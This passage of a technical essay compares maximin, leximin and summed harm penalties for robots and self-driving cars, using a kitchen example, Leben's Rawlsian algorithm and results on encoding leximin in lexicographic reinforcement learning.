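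Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured a more extreme case on US census data. One method sets a different decision threshold for each group to equalize the groups' rates of true and false positives. It reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off group, defined by race and sex together, which it should have protected. On a measure that gives positive and negative cases equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group. However, a sensible auditor would have rejected most of these models, because accuracy stayed within one point of the original in only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a gap by race or sex.

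Leveling down can also happen in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to show ads for opportunities more evenly across groups. The system improved the figures that the settlement required Meta to report, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's measures didn't prevent this because they didn't require total views to stay the same.

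A criterion based on maximin can still allow leveling down if it requires equality. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers rules that require the worst-off members of different groups to be equally well off. A designer can satisfy such a rule by making the worst-off members of one group even worse off.

The proposed repairs use absolute levels. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up", in which designers set a minimum recall that every group must reach, without requiring the groups to be equal. The fixed limit on Ana's loss works the same way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a floor for each group, based on how the group would fare without any fairness requirement. In the kitchen example, whether such a floor rules out B depends on the choice it is based on. When B's task reward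 is 21, a robot with no penalty chooses B, so a floor based on that choice would still allow B. A floor based on what the robot does under a summed penalty, which is option A at moderate values of β, would rule B out.

### How to run the test

A designer can look for leveling down in the penalty function first, by starting with a loss of 10 for Ana and 0 for everyone else, raising the other losses, and checking whether the penalty ever falls. The test needs to raise several losses together, and by large amounts. If only Ben's loss rises, the inequality penalty doesn't change, because eight other students still lose nothing. The group penalty of Beckers and colleagues rises with each small increase, then drops by 100 when Ana's loss no longer exceeds the average by the threshold.

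To test a trained robot, give it two ways to cook the same dinner. Ana loses 10 in both, and in the harmful version each of the other nine loses 9 as well. The designer then varies the difference in task reward and finds the point at which the robot switches. At β = 1, the harmful version must earn this much more than the harmless one before the robot prefers it:

| Penalty | Extra task reward needed |
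|---|---|
| Inequality penalty | −9 |
| Maximin penalty | 0 |
| Summed penalty | 81 |

A negative number means the robot will give up task reward to do the harm. The designer should include the case of exactly equal rewards, in which a leximin robot should always choose the harmless version. A maximin robot may also choose it in some training runs, so a single run without harm isn't evidence that the penalty is safe.

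## Breaking ties with leximin: what it repairs and what it leaves

A leximin robot always chooses the harmless version in that test because it keeps comparing after the largest losses tie. With each option's losses sorted from largest to smallest, the four lists are:

| Position in the sorted list | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 to 10 | 0 each | 9 each | 8 each | 0 each |

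Leximin ranks A above B in the second position. C beats both in the first position, so leximin does not compare the other nine students. From best to worst, the ranking by harm alone is D, C, A, B.

### What the tie-break repairs

Leximin satisfies strong Pareto because of its tie-break. Suppose nobody loses more in option x than in option y, and somebody loses less. Then the largest loss in x is no bigger than the largest in y, the second-largest is no bigger than the second-largest in y, and so on down the sorted lists. The lists can't be identical, because the losses in x have a smaller total. At the first position where they differ, x has the smaller loss, so leximin ranks x above y. Leben (2019) gives a similar proof in *Ethics for Robots* for a rule he designed for self-driving cars.

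So the robot now incurs a penalty for harming Ben, even though Ana will lose 10 anyway. Each additional student it harms as much as Ben makes the outcome worse.

But leximin treats the other nine students just as maximin treats all ten. Suppose Ana loses 10 whatever happens. The robot can take 9 from Ben and nothing from anyone else, or it can take 8.9 from Ben and 8.9 from each of the other eight. Leximin ranks the second option as better because it lowers the second-largest loss from 9 to 8.9. That reduces Ben's loss by 0.1 but adds 71.2 to the other eight students' total loss.

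### Near-ties

A ranks above B only because Ana loses exactly 10 in both. Exact ties are common in simple models. If every dinner uses up the same piece of Ana's fish, her loss is the same each time. Whole-number losses, such as the failed tests that Choudhury and colleagues counted, also tie often.

The way a designer measures harm can also produce ties. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes a maximin term for the greatest possible harm, regardless of how likely it is, and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) has a similar one. If the scale of harm stops at death, and most maneuvers carry some remote possibility of killing someone, most maneuvers will tie on this measure. Both systems also penalize total risk, so they don't depend on a tie-break to protect the remaining road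 users.

Now suppose that in option B the robot wastes slightly less of Ana's food, so she loses 9.99 instead of 10, while the other nine students still lose 9 each. Leximin ranks B higher because its largest loss is 9.99 rather than 10. The robot then imposes a total loss of 81 units on nine students to spare Ana 0.01, a ratio of 8,100 to 1.

Leximin still prefers B at 9.999 and at 9.9999, and switches to A only at exactly 10. Maximin also prefers B at 9.99, but with a caring coefficient of 1 its two penalties differ by only 0.01, so a maximin robot would choose A if A earned 0.02 more task reward than B. Leximin doesn't account for the size of Ana's gain, so it gives a designer no comparable way to tell a trivial improvement from a large one.

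This matters because a real robot has to estimate losses. Suppose Ana truly loses 10 in both A and B, but each of the robot's two estimates contains a small random error. If the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, B's estimate is lower half the time, so a leximin robot chooses B on about half of the evenings. A maximin robot that breaks ties at random would do the same. If there were ten possible dinners, and Ana lost 10 in all of them but only one spared the other students, the leximin robot would choose that one about one evening in ten.

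More accurate estimates don't help unless they are perfect, because an error of any size can break the tie. A designer can treat nearly equal losses as tied, though this complicates training. Before relying on leximin, the designer should repeat the comparison of A and B with small random errors added to every loss. A penalty that passes with exact numbers may well fail when the errors are added.

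### The axioms behind leximin

In the 1970s, economists worked out which principles lead to leximin. In terms of losses, the main ones are:

- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter who bears which loss. If Ana and Ben swap losses, the ranking stays the same.
- **Strong Pareto:** as before, harm that benefits no one makes an outcome worse.
- **Separability:** people who lose the same amount in both outcomes don't affect how the outcomes compare.
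- **Hammond equity:** suppose two outcomes differ for only two people, and the same one of them has the larger loss in both. Then the outcome in which that person loses less is at least as good, however much more the other person loses.

Maximin goes wrong because it violates separability. Ana's loss is the same in A and B, so its size shouldn't affect which option is better, but under maximin it does. If she lost nothing in either option, A would be better because its largest loss would be 0, compared with 9 in B. Because she loses 10 in both, the options tie. Leximin and the summed penalty both satisfy separability.

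Anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity are enough to single out leximin, if the ranking is also transitive and covers every possible distribution of losses. Together, these conditions imply separability. A related result assumes separability instead of Hammond equity, and also assumes that we can tell which of two people loses more but not by how much. Combined with anonymity and strong Pareto, these assumptions leave only leximin and its mirror image, which gives priority to whoever loses least. Even a weak concern for the worse-off rules out the mirror image.

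The restriction favors leximin because a sum depends on information we don't have. Suppose one student loses 10 in one outcome, and two students lose 6 each in another. The first outcome has the smaller total, 10 against 12. If we square every loss, which keeps the losses in the same order, the first outcome has the larger total, 100 against 72. Leximin ranks the second outcome as better either way. This is an advantage for someone who only wants to rank harms. It is less useful for a penalty, because a designer needs to know the size of the harm to weigh it against task reward.

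### How Hammond equity leads to option C

The summed penalty satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, and it prefers A to C. So those three principles don't force anyone to choose C. Hammond equity does, through a series of small changes that each involve Ana and one other student:

| | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Cleo's loss | Loss of each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
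| Spare Ana 0.2 and take 8 from Ben | 9.8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare Ana 0.2 and take 8 from Cleo | 9.6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Do the same with each of the other seven | 8.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Spare Ana another 0.2 at nobody's expense (option C) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Ana loses more than the other student before and after each of the first nine changes, so by Hammond equity none of them makes things worse. The last change helps Ana and hurts nobody, so by strong Pareto it is an improvement. C must therefore rank above A.

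Each of the nine changes takes 40 units from another student for every unit it spares Ana. Anyone who thinks Ben's loss of 8 matters more than Ana's gain of 0.2 should reject the argument at its first step. They can still accept the Pigou-Dalton principle, which allows the robot to move 0.2 of Ana's loss to Ben but not to make Ben lose another 7.8.

Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows that if a society follows leximin whenever all but two people are indifferent between the options, it must follow leximin in every other case too. The result assumes that the society's rule covers every possible pattern of welfare and compares any two options without regard to a third.

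This makes it risky to test a rule with only two bystanders. In a kitchen with two students, the total loss is 16 under the equivalent of C and 10 under the equivalent of A. The extra loss may seem acceptable for the sake of sparing the worse-off student. But a designer who accepts leximin on that basis has also accepted option C and its equivalent for any number of students.

Many people accept some exchanges of this kind. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* reports an experiment in which participants chose to harm a group rather than a single person in 59% of trials, even though the group suffered more in total. This doesn't show that they would accept an unlimited amount of extra harm.

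### Leben's algorithm for self-driving cars

*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) proposed a rule of this kind for collisions in which a car can't avoid harming someone. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each maneuver and picks the maneuver whose lowest probability is highest. If some maneuvers tie, it sets the tied values aside and compares the next-lowest ones. If it runs out of values, it chooses at random.

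*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) describes a case in which four pedestrians step out in front of a car with one passenger. The car can brake, but would still hit them, or it can swerve into a wall.

| Maneuver | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
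| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The algorithm compares 0.05 with 0.01 and doesn't use the last column, so the car brakes and hits the pedestrians. This raises the lowest chance of survival by 4 percentage points and adds 2.78 expected deaths. If the collision left the pedestrians with a 0.01 chance and the wall left the passenger with a 0.05 chance, the car would swerve, although the expected deaths from each option would hardly change. Everyone's chance of survival starts at 0.99, so comparing losses instead of levels would give the same result. Braking is like option C, in which many people suffer almost as much as one person would have.

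Leben predicts that, over millions of interactions, cars that minimize total harm would have fewer collisions, while cars that protect the worst-off person might have fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this in a simulation but doesn't report one. The example gives some reason for doubt, because the algorithm chooses the maneuver with almost four times as many expected deaths.

Some critics object that such a car would hit a motorcyclist who wears a helmet rather than one who doesn't, because the helmet improves the rider's chances. That seems unfair to careful people. Leben replies that these dilemmas are far too rare for anyone to give up a helmet over them, and that the algorithm doesn't target anybody. A car that minimized total harm would make the same choice, so the objection is not a reason to prefer a summed penalty.

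### Counting tied losses

"Setting the tied values aside" can mean removing every copy of a tied value or removing one copy from each list. Leben originally proposed removing every copy. He later illustrated the problem with this using a version of the trolley problem in which a car either lets five people die or sacrifices one. Each death has a value of −99 and each survival a value of 0. If the car removes every −99, only zeros remain on both sides, so it chooses at random and three people die on average. If it removes one −99 from each list, it next compares −99 with 0 and saves the five, so only one person dies.

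Only the version that sets aside one copy of the lowest value at a time is leximin. The original version violates strong Pareto. It ranks an outcome with benefits of (1, 2, 2) equally with one of (1, 1, 2), even though the second person is better off in the first outcome and nobody is worse off. Leben says he missed this because he had mostly considered two-person cases, and he switched to leximin.

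A programmer can make the same mistake by removing duplicates before sorting the losses. Comparing losses of (10, 0, 0) with losses of (10, 10, 0) exposes the error, because a correct leximin function ranks the first list as better, while the faulty one ranks the two as equal. Comparing A with B doesn't expose it, because A's 0 still beats B's 9 after every 10 is removed.

Switching to leximin creates a difficulty for the philosophical argument behind the algorithm. Harsanyi held that a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average. Leben agrees that such a person should maximize expected value, but he denies that this leads to the highest average. Behind a "thick" veil of ignorance, people know which outcomes are possible but not how many people will get each one. They can't calculate an average, so they choose maximin to be safe.

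But leximin depends on how many people get each outcome, since otherwise it couldn't distinguish five deaths from one. If people behind the veil have that information, they can calculate an average, and Harsanyi's argument applies again. Leben thinks Rawls would have preferred the version that sets aside every copy, but he adopts leximin, largely because it satisfies the Pareto requirement. He also argues that someone who could turn out to be anybody has reason to care whether one person suffers or two. That is a good reason to count equal losses, but it doesn't explain why the count should stop mattering when the losses differ by 0.01.

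### Keeling's objections

Keeling (2019) defends the use of simplified dilemmas like these in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but still helps to predict how real gases behave. He argues that if a feature of an action matters morally in a simplified case, we should expect it to matter in messier cases too, unless we have good reason to think those cases are radically different.

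This reasoning counts against leximin. With five people on one side and one on the other, all facing the same risk, leximin saves the five, so the number of people matters. But if each of the five would have a 0.051 chance of survival without help and the one would have a 0.05 chance, leximin saves the one. It is hard to see why a difference of 0.001 should make four additional lives irrelevant.

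Keeling has also criticized Leben's algorithm directly. He points out that leximin with complete information saves the greater number when the choice is between many lives and one. The coin toss results from restricting the information. This fits Leben's later account, since someone who doesn't know how many people share an outcome has to count that outcome only once.

Another of his arguments relies on an axiom of expected utility theory called the Archimedean property. Suppose X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. Then there must be some gamble, with a high enough probability of X and a small enough probability of Z, that is still better than Y. Leximin can violate this axiom when it compares people's chances of survival:

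| Option | Ana's chance of survival | Ben's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Leximin ranks X above Y because Ana's chance is the same in both and Ben's is higher in X. It ranks Y above Z because the lowest chance is 10% in Y and 9% in Z. A gamble that almost always leads to X but has a one-in-a-million chance of Z lowers Ana's overall chance of survival by one in a hundred million. Leximin therefore ranks Y above the gamble, even though Y lowers Ben's chance from about 90% to 50%. Making the gamble safer doesn't change this as long as any risk of Z remains.

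This is the near-tie failure again, with probabilities in place of food. Plain maximin avoids this particular violation when it compares chances of survival, because a tiny change in Ana's chance changes the minimum only slightly. A designer who adds the tie-break gains strong Pareto but loses this continuity.

A supporter of Rawls could reject the axiom. The philosopher Daskal regards a closely related axiom, continuity, as the source of a fundamental disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. He thinks rejecting continuity is the most natural reply to Harsanyi, but argues that this reply fails to defend the difference principle. The reply is even less promising for leximin. Perhaps some losses are so terrible that we shouldn't accept any risk of them for a minor gain. But leximin would need such a break between every loss and the next smaller one, including between losing 10 units of food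 and losing 9.99.

Keeling also questions whether a chance of survival is the right thing to distribute. Rawls's argument concerns primary goods, which people need whatever else they want. Survival is clearly a primary good, but a probability of survival may not be. If it isn't, the people behind the veil are choosing between gambles, and the axioms of expected utility theory become harder to dismiss.

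### How the harm comes about

Keeling gives a case in which the size of the losses isn't all that matters. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. The car could instead save them by driving into the motorcyclist, which would kill the rider. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because morality doesn't require it to kill one person to prevent another from causing several deaths.

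Leximin applied to the deaths alone requires the car to hit the motorcyclist, because one death is better than several. The summed penalty requires this too. A different baseline changes the result under both rules. If the designer measures losses against what would have happened had the car simply braked, the pedestrians' deaths don't count as losses the car caused. Braking then has a penalty of zero, while hitting the motorcyclist may have a large one.

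Leben also measures changes from an earlier state instead of final levels, so he rejects an action that would leave everybody at a health of 30 but lower one person's health by 60. His version compares gains too, which the kitchen penalty counts as zero even with leximin.

### Harm over time

A robot usually makes many decisions in a row, so its designer must choose how to combine losses that occur at different times. Leben treats moments in time like separate people. In his decision tree, a sequence whose lowest value is 4 beats one that ends at 15 but passes through −33. He doesn't think later benefits justify exposing the worst-off person to terrible harm.

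That is a sensible safeguard against severe harm but a poor way to add up minor losses. To avoid taking 1.1 from Ana once, the robot would take 1 from her on each of a hundred evenings. As with maximin, the designer has to measure each student's loss over the whole period, and should use a separate limit for any harm too severe to make up for later.

Leben also describes how a car could steer by his rule. It would use a map in which dangerous places are hills and the destination is a valley, and it would move downhill and around the hills. Each hill's height depends on how much a collision there would harm the worst-off person. Leben calls this height a leximin value, but it doesn't reflect harm to anyone else. A collision that would kill one person and one that would kill thirty produce hills of the same height, so the car is following maximin again.

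## Training an agent to follow a leximin penalty

Leben's map falls back to maximin because each hill has only one height. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because the agent receives a single number after each action, and no formula that gives each outcome a single number can reproduce a leximin ranking of continuous losses.

### Why one number isn't enough

Suppose there were a penalty P that was lower for every outcome that leximin ranks as better. Take two students. Ana loses x, which can be any number between 5 and 10, and Ben loses either 1 or nothing. Leximin prefers Ben to lose nothing, so for every x

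P(x, 0) < P(x, 1)

Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, so for each x we can pick a fraction between these two penalties. The gaps for two different values of x can't overlap. If x is smaller than y, leximin ranks (x, 1) above (y, 0), so P(x, 1) is below P(y, 0) and the whole gap for x lies below the gap for y. Each x therefore has a different fraction. But fractions can be listed one by one and the numbers between 5 and 10 can't, so there are too few fractions for every x to have its own, and P can't exist.

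The proof doesn't assume that P is smooth or even continuous, so changing the formula won't help. But in *Leximin Approximation*, Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) note that a single number can work if any two different values are at least some minimum distance apart, an exception they credit to Yager.

Whole-number losses from 0 to 10 meet this condition. If we sort the ten students' losses from largest to smallest, we can read them as the digits of a ten-digit number in base 11. Comparing two such numbers means comparing their first digits, then their second digits if the first tie, and so on, which is how leximin compares losses. The first digit has 11⁹, or 2,357,947,691, times the weight of the last.

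| Option | Penalty | Penalty divided by 11⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23,579,476,910 | 10 |
| B | 25,701,629,831 | 10.9 |
| C | 20,749,939,680 | 8.8 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The order is D, C, A, B, as it should be. But the robot maximizes task reward minus penalty, and A beats doing nothing only if the caring coefficient β is below about 0.00000000085. If β is 1/11⁹, the penalties are those in the last column, and the total rewards are 10 for A, 10.1 for B and 11.2 for C. B beats A again, because taking 9 from each of nine students adds only 0.9 to the penalty, while B earns 1 more in task reward. So a penalty can rank harms exactly as leximin does and still give most of them very little weight.

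The smaller losses are also very hard to learn about. Suppose chance raises the largest loss by 1 on one evening in ten. The robot then needs roughly 11 evenings to notice a change of 1 in the second-largest loss, about 1,300 for the third-largest, and 121 times as many for each further position, reaching about 5 × 10¹⁷ for the tenth. Neural networks also often use 32-bit arithmetic, which near 23 billion can represent only every 2,048th whole number, so rounding usually erases one extra unit of loss in the last three positions. Weights that decline more gradually avoid these problems but no longer reproduce leximin.

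Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, study a smooth formula that approaches leximin. For losses, the formula is the sum of exp(c · Lᵢ) over all bystanders, where Lᵢ is bystander i's loss and a larger c gives more weight to the largest losses. They prove that, with n bystanders, the two largest losses come within about (log n)/c of their leximin values. With ten students, a guarantee of 0.1 requires c = 23, and a loss of 10 then adds nearly 10¹⁰⁰ to the sum. The guarantee does not cover the third-largest loss or any smaller ones, which can stay far from their leximin values even when c is very large.

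### What an ordinary reward function can express

Giving the agent a separate reward for each student and combining them offers only limited help with the problem, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule that ranks its policies by their expected returns on each. If one ordinary reward function produces the same ranking of all policies, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

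The reason, roughly, is that a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two policies have the same expected return on every original reward, the rule must rank them equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns too. By linear algebra, the single reward's return must then be a weighted sum of the original rewards' returns, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate note the similarity to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from a similar assumption about groups.

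Their corollaries cover the rules that matter here:

- Maximizing the lowest expected return doesn't fit an ordinary reward, unless one of the returns is the lowest under every policy. In the kitchen, that would mean Ana is always the worst-hit.
- A lexicographic order doesn't fit if at least two of the rewards matter and are neither equivalent nor exact opposites.
- Maximizing one return once another has reached a threshold doesn't fit, unless the two rewards are equivalent or the threshold makes no difference.

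These results concern the ranking of all policies. For any one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes it optimal, but a designer would have to know the policy already to choose that reward. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank mediocre policies correctly.

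This is compatible with the maximin penalty described earlier, even though that penalty is an ordinary reward received in the final state. The penalty measures the expected largest loss, while the theorem's maximin rule concerns the largest expected loss. If a coin flip decides whether Ana or Ben loses 10, each has an expected loss of 5, the same as if both lost 5 for certain, so any rule of the kind in the theorem must rank the two policies equally. The final-state penalty is 10 for the coin flip and 5 for the certain losses.

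This requires the final state to contain everything the penalty depends on. Skalse and Abate discuss a similar exception, in which an environment's states record everything that has happened and a designer can transform an agent's return in any way. They object that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward may not work in another one. Both objections apply to the kitchen, since the designer needs ten baselines and ten value functions, and would need new ones for a new dormitory.

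### Where the task reward goes

If the designer gives losses strict priority over the task reward, the robot chooses option D, which has no losses, and never cooks. If the task reward has strict priority, the robot always chooses B. The designer can instead set a minimum task reward and minimize losses among the options that reach it, or cap losses and maximize the task reward among the options within the cap.

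| Rule | Options that qualify | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward of at least 20, then leximin | A, B, C | C |
| Task reward of at least 20.5, then leximin | B | B |
| No loss above 10, then task reward | A, B, C, D | B |
| No loss above 8, then task reward | C, D | C |
| No loss above 7, then task reward | D | D |
| Largest loss at most 10 and every other at most 1, then task reward | A, D | A |

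The floor guarantees a dinner but doesn't limit the harm, so the robot serves one even if every available dinner would cause a severe allergic reaction. The cap lets the robot refuse, but it doesn't penalize losses below it, so the robot chooses B when the cap is 10. Separate caps for different positions in the sorted list are better. They are the only rule in the table that produces A, though the designer has to know in advance that a dinner like A exists.

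Tercan and Prabhu study rules with caps and floors of this kind in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each objective except the last has a threshold, and any value beyond it counts as equal to the threshold. They distinguish these absolute thresholds from slack, which is measured from the best achievable value. For example, a threshold could require arriving within 30 minutes, while slack could allow a trip up to 20% longer than the fastest possible one. For losses, the two coincide whenever the robot has the option of doing nothing, because the best achievable loss is then zero. Slack is often more convenient for the task reward, because a designer may not know that the best dinner is worth 21 but can still ask for one within 5% of the best, which allows A, B and C.

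It is probably best to use both. The agent first applies a cap on severe losses, so that nothing can override it. It then applies the task floor, uses leximin to choose among the remaining options, and breaks any ties by task reward. If no dinner stays within the cap, the robot does nothing. Tercan and Prabhu observe that an agent can handle an ordered list of thresholds as a series of constrained problems. It checks whether it can meet the most important threshold, adds the next, and continues until it can't meet them all together.

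### Optimizing one position at a time

Leximin itself also needs a series of problems. Hartman and colleagues describe a procedure from Ogryczak and Śliwiński, which for losses runs as follows:

1. Keep only the policies that meet the cap and the task floor.
2. Find the smallest achievable value of the largest loss.
3. Keep the policies whose largest loss is within a tolerance ε of that value.
4. Among these, find the smallest achievable second-largest loss, and again keep the policies within ε of it.
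5. Repeat for every remaining position, then choose by task reward.

With a floor of 20 and a tolerance of zero, the robot starts with A, B and C and keeps only C, whose largest loss, 8, is the smallest of the three. With a tolerance of 2, it keeps all three at that step, then compares their second-largest losses and keeps only A, whose second-largest loss is 0. Besides absorbing numerical error, the tolerance therefore sets how much more Ana may lose for the sake of the other nine, and it repairs the near-tie failure for differences smaller than ε.

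It is a crude repair, though. At a tolerance of 1.99 the robot still chooses C. The result also depends on options the robot may never take. Suppose there is also a dinner at which each of the ten students loses 7.5, with the same task reward of 20. The lowest maximum loss among the options is now 7.5, so A's loss of 10 is outside the tolerance, and the robot chooses between the new dinner and C. Adding the dinner therefore raises the total loss from 10 to at least 75.

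Many standard optimization methods don't work with a limit on the second-largest loss, because two models can each meet the limit while a random mixture of them exceeds it. In an example from Diana and colleagues, one model has errors of 0.5 and 0 on two groups, and another has errors of 0 and 0.5. Each model's second-largest error is 0, but choosing between them at random gives both groups an expected error of 0.25. The remedy is to limit the sum of the two largest losses, then the sum of the three largest, and so on. Once the largest loss is fixed at its minimum, minimizing the sum of the two largest is the same as minimizing the second-largest.

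With ten students there are 1,023 groups whose losses might need a limit, but nobody has to list them. The sum of the t largest losses equals the smallest value, over all numbers y, of

t · y + Σ max(0, Lᵢ − y)

The two largest losses in option B are 10 and 9, and y = 9 gives their sum, 18 + 1 = 19. Diana and colleagues use another shortcut, an algorithm that alternates between an auditor and a learner. The auditor sorts the groups' errors and puts all the weight on the most badly violated limit, and the learner trains on the weighted errors. If the algorithm were adapted to the robot, each learner step would be ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of losses. The result would be a lottery over policies, so it would limit each student's average loss but not anyone's loss on a particular evening.

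A popular alternative finds bystanders whose outcomes can't improve without harming someone else, fixes their values, and continues with the rest. Hartman and colleagues show that this procedure can run forever. If two people share one unit, the best split is 0.5 each. A slightly inaccurate solver might return 0.49, and then either person could still get 0.51, so the procedure never fixes anyone's value.

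### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

Recent algorithms train on an ordered list of objectives directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, do so by adjusting the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its return fastest. They compute one gradient for each objective. Then they look for the direction closest to the gradient of the least important objective, among those that don't make any more important objective worse. If gᵢ is the gradient for objective i and d is the direction of the update, the condition is

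gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every more important objective i

Sometimes no direction satisfies all the conditions, and sometimes an important objective stops improving. So at each update the algorithm picks a random number N and works only on the N most important objectives. If it can't find a direction for these, it drops the least important one.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of importance. Of the four methods they compared, only theirs completed every objective on all three maps. On the map with one goal, Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm scored 714 for reaching the goal but −19 for avoiding the obstacle, where 0 is perfect. Qiu and colleagues' method scored 427 for the goal and 0 for the obstacle. Without the random choice of N, it scored 704 and −12.

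They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and use little force, in that order. It scored 108 for moving forward, compared with 62 under a standard algorithm trained on a weighted sum, and its penalty for using force was 16 compared with 27. But it scored lower for staying upright, the most important objective, at 543 compared with 571. That difference is within the variation between runs, and Qiu and colleagues attribute it to dividing the training time among the objectives. Still, training may not respect the order of priorities set in the algorithm.

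*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that crosses a grid on which it sometimes slips. The agent first minimizes the expected cost of the worst single step and then the total cost. Most planning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the immediate cost and the expected value of the next state. The equation fails for a maximum, such as the cost of the worst step, because whether the next step matters depends on the worst cost so far. Adding that worst cost to the state solves the problem. Similarly, a robot whose penalty depends on losses built up over many evenings would have to keep track of each student's loss.

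Using the maximum can also let the agent wander forever instead of reaching its goal, because once it has taken a step with a penalty of 30, later steps with penalties of 30 or less add nothing. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the agent to 200 steps and giving it a penalty of a million if it runs out. In their test, two cells connected the halves of the grid, one with a penalty of 90 and the other with a penalty of 30, and every other cell had a penalty of 20. The agent went through the cell with the penalty of 30. In the run they print, it entered that cell five times, though slipping may explain some of the repeats.

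Both algorithms need a fixed order of objectives, but leximin gives priority to whoever loses most, and that person can change during training. If the objectives were ranked by name, with Ana first, then Ben, then Cleo and so on, the robot would take 100 from Ben to spare Ana 1. Qiu and colleagues list fixed priorities as a limitation of their method. But a designer can define the objectives by position instead of by name: minus the largest loss in the final state, minus the second-largest, and so on. Each of these is an ordinary reward, and their order never changes, so either kind of algorithm could in principle train on them. If nothing in the kitchen happens by chance, this is exactly leximin. Neither paper tests this. Qiu and colleagues ran their algorithm with up to 100 objectives, but only to time the calculation of the update direction. They report how well the agent met its objectives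 only for tasks with three or four.

Tercan and Prabhu found that lexicographic versions of Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, perform badly when the main objective is to reach a goal and the others depend on the route taken. A robot that must finish dinner while harming as few students as possible has this kind of task, so policy gradients are the better choice.

### How tolerances accumulate

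Training never finds an exact minimum, so every step of the sequential procedure needs some tolerance, and a small error in one position can cause a large one further down. Diana and colleagues show this with three groups and two classifiers, where α can be any tiny number:

| Classifier | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Error on group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 + 2α | 0 | 0.5 |
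| Even mixture | 0.5 + α | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Exact leximin chooses the first classifier, because any use of the second raises the largest error. If the designer tolerates a largest error of 0.5 + α, the procedure can choose the even mixture, and does so because its second-largest error is much lower. This raises the smallest error from 0 to 0.25, and these effects compound with more groups.

Diana and colleagues respond by changing the definition of success. They accept a model if it is nearly optimal at every position for some set of small tolerances, which the mixture is. Hartman and colleagues take a similar approach. They call an outcome approximately optimal if no other outcome is at least as good in all the earlier positions and better by more than the permitted error in the next. With this definition, errors hardly accumulate. If each step is accurate to within a fixed amount ε, so is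 the final result, however many people there are. If each step achieves only a fraction α of the best possible benefit, the result is accurate to a factor of

α² / (1 − α + α²)

which is about 0.89 when α is 0.9. (The proof concerns benefits, so a designer whose losses never exceed 10 would use 10 minus the loss.)

Abernethy and colleagues are more pessimistic because they measure how far each position ends up from its true leximin value. They construct a set of possible outcomes in which the exact answer is (0, 0, 1), but for any tolerance above zero, however small, the procedure can return an outcome whose two lowest values are almost exactly right and whose highest is 0.75. This is compatible with the result of Hartman and colleagues, who guarantee that the procedure made good use of the options left after its earlier errors. Their guarantee still allows a student to lose 2.5 who would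 have lost nothing under exact leximin.

Abernethy and colleagues prove that a small enough tolerance works when the possible outcomes form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The expected losses a robot can produce in a finite environment have this shape if the robot may randomize between policies. But how small the tolerance must be depends on the environment. The three-group example is also a polytope, and there the tolerance must be far below α, which a designer wouldn't know.

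Errors also accumulate over time. Zhang and colleagues apply their tolerance at every step, so an agent that gives up 0.1 on each of 200 steps could fall short by 20 in total. Tercan and Prabhu report that an earlier method had a guarantee, but only for tolerances generally too tight to be useful. Training can also fail. If each of ten stages succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Hartman and colleagues suggest running each stage several times and keeping the best result. Retraining the robot with half the tolerance and comparing all ten losses is also useful, since the largest two may barely move while the third changes a lot.

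## Combining the largest loss with the other losses

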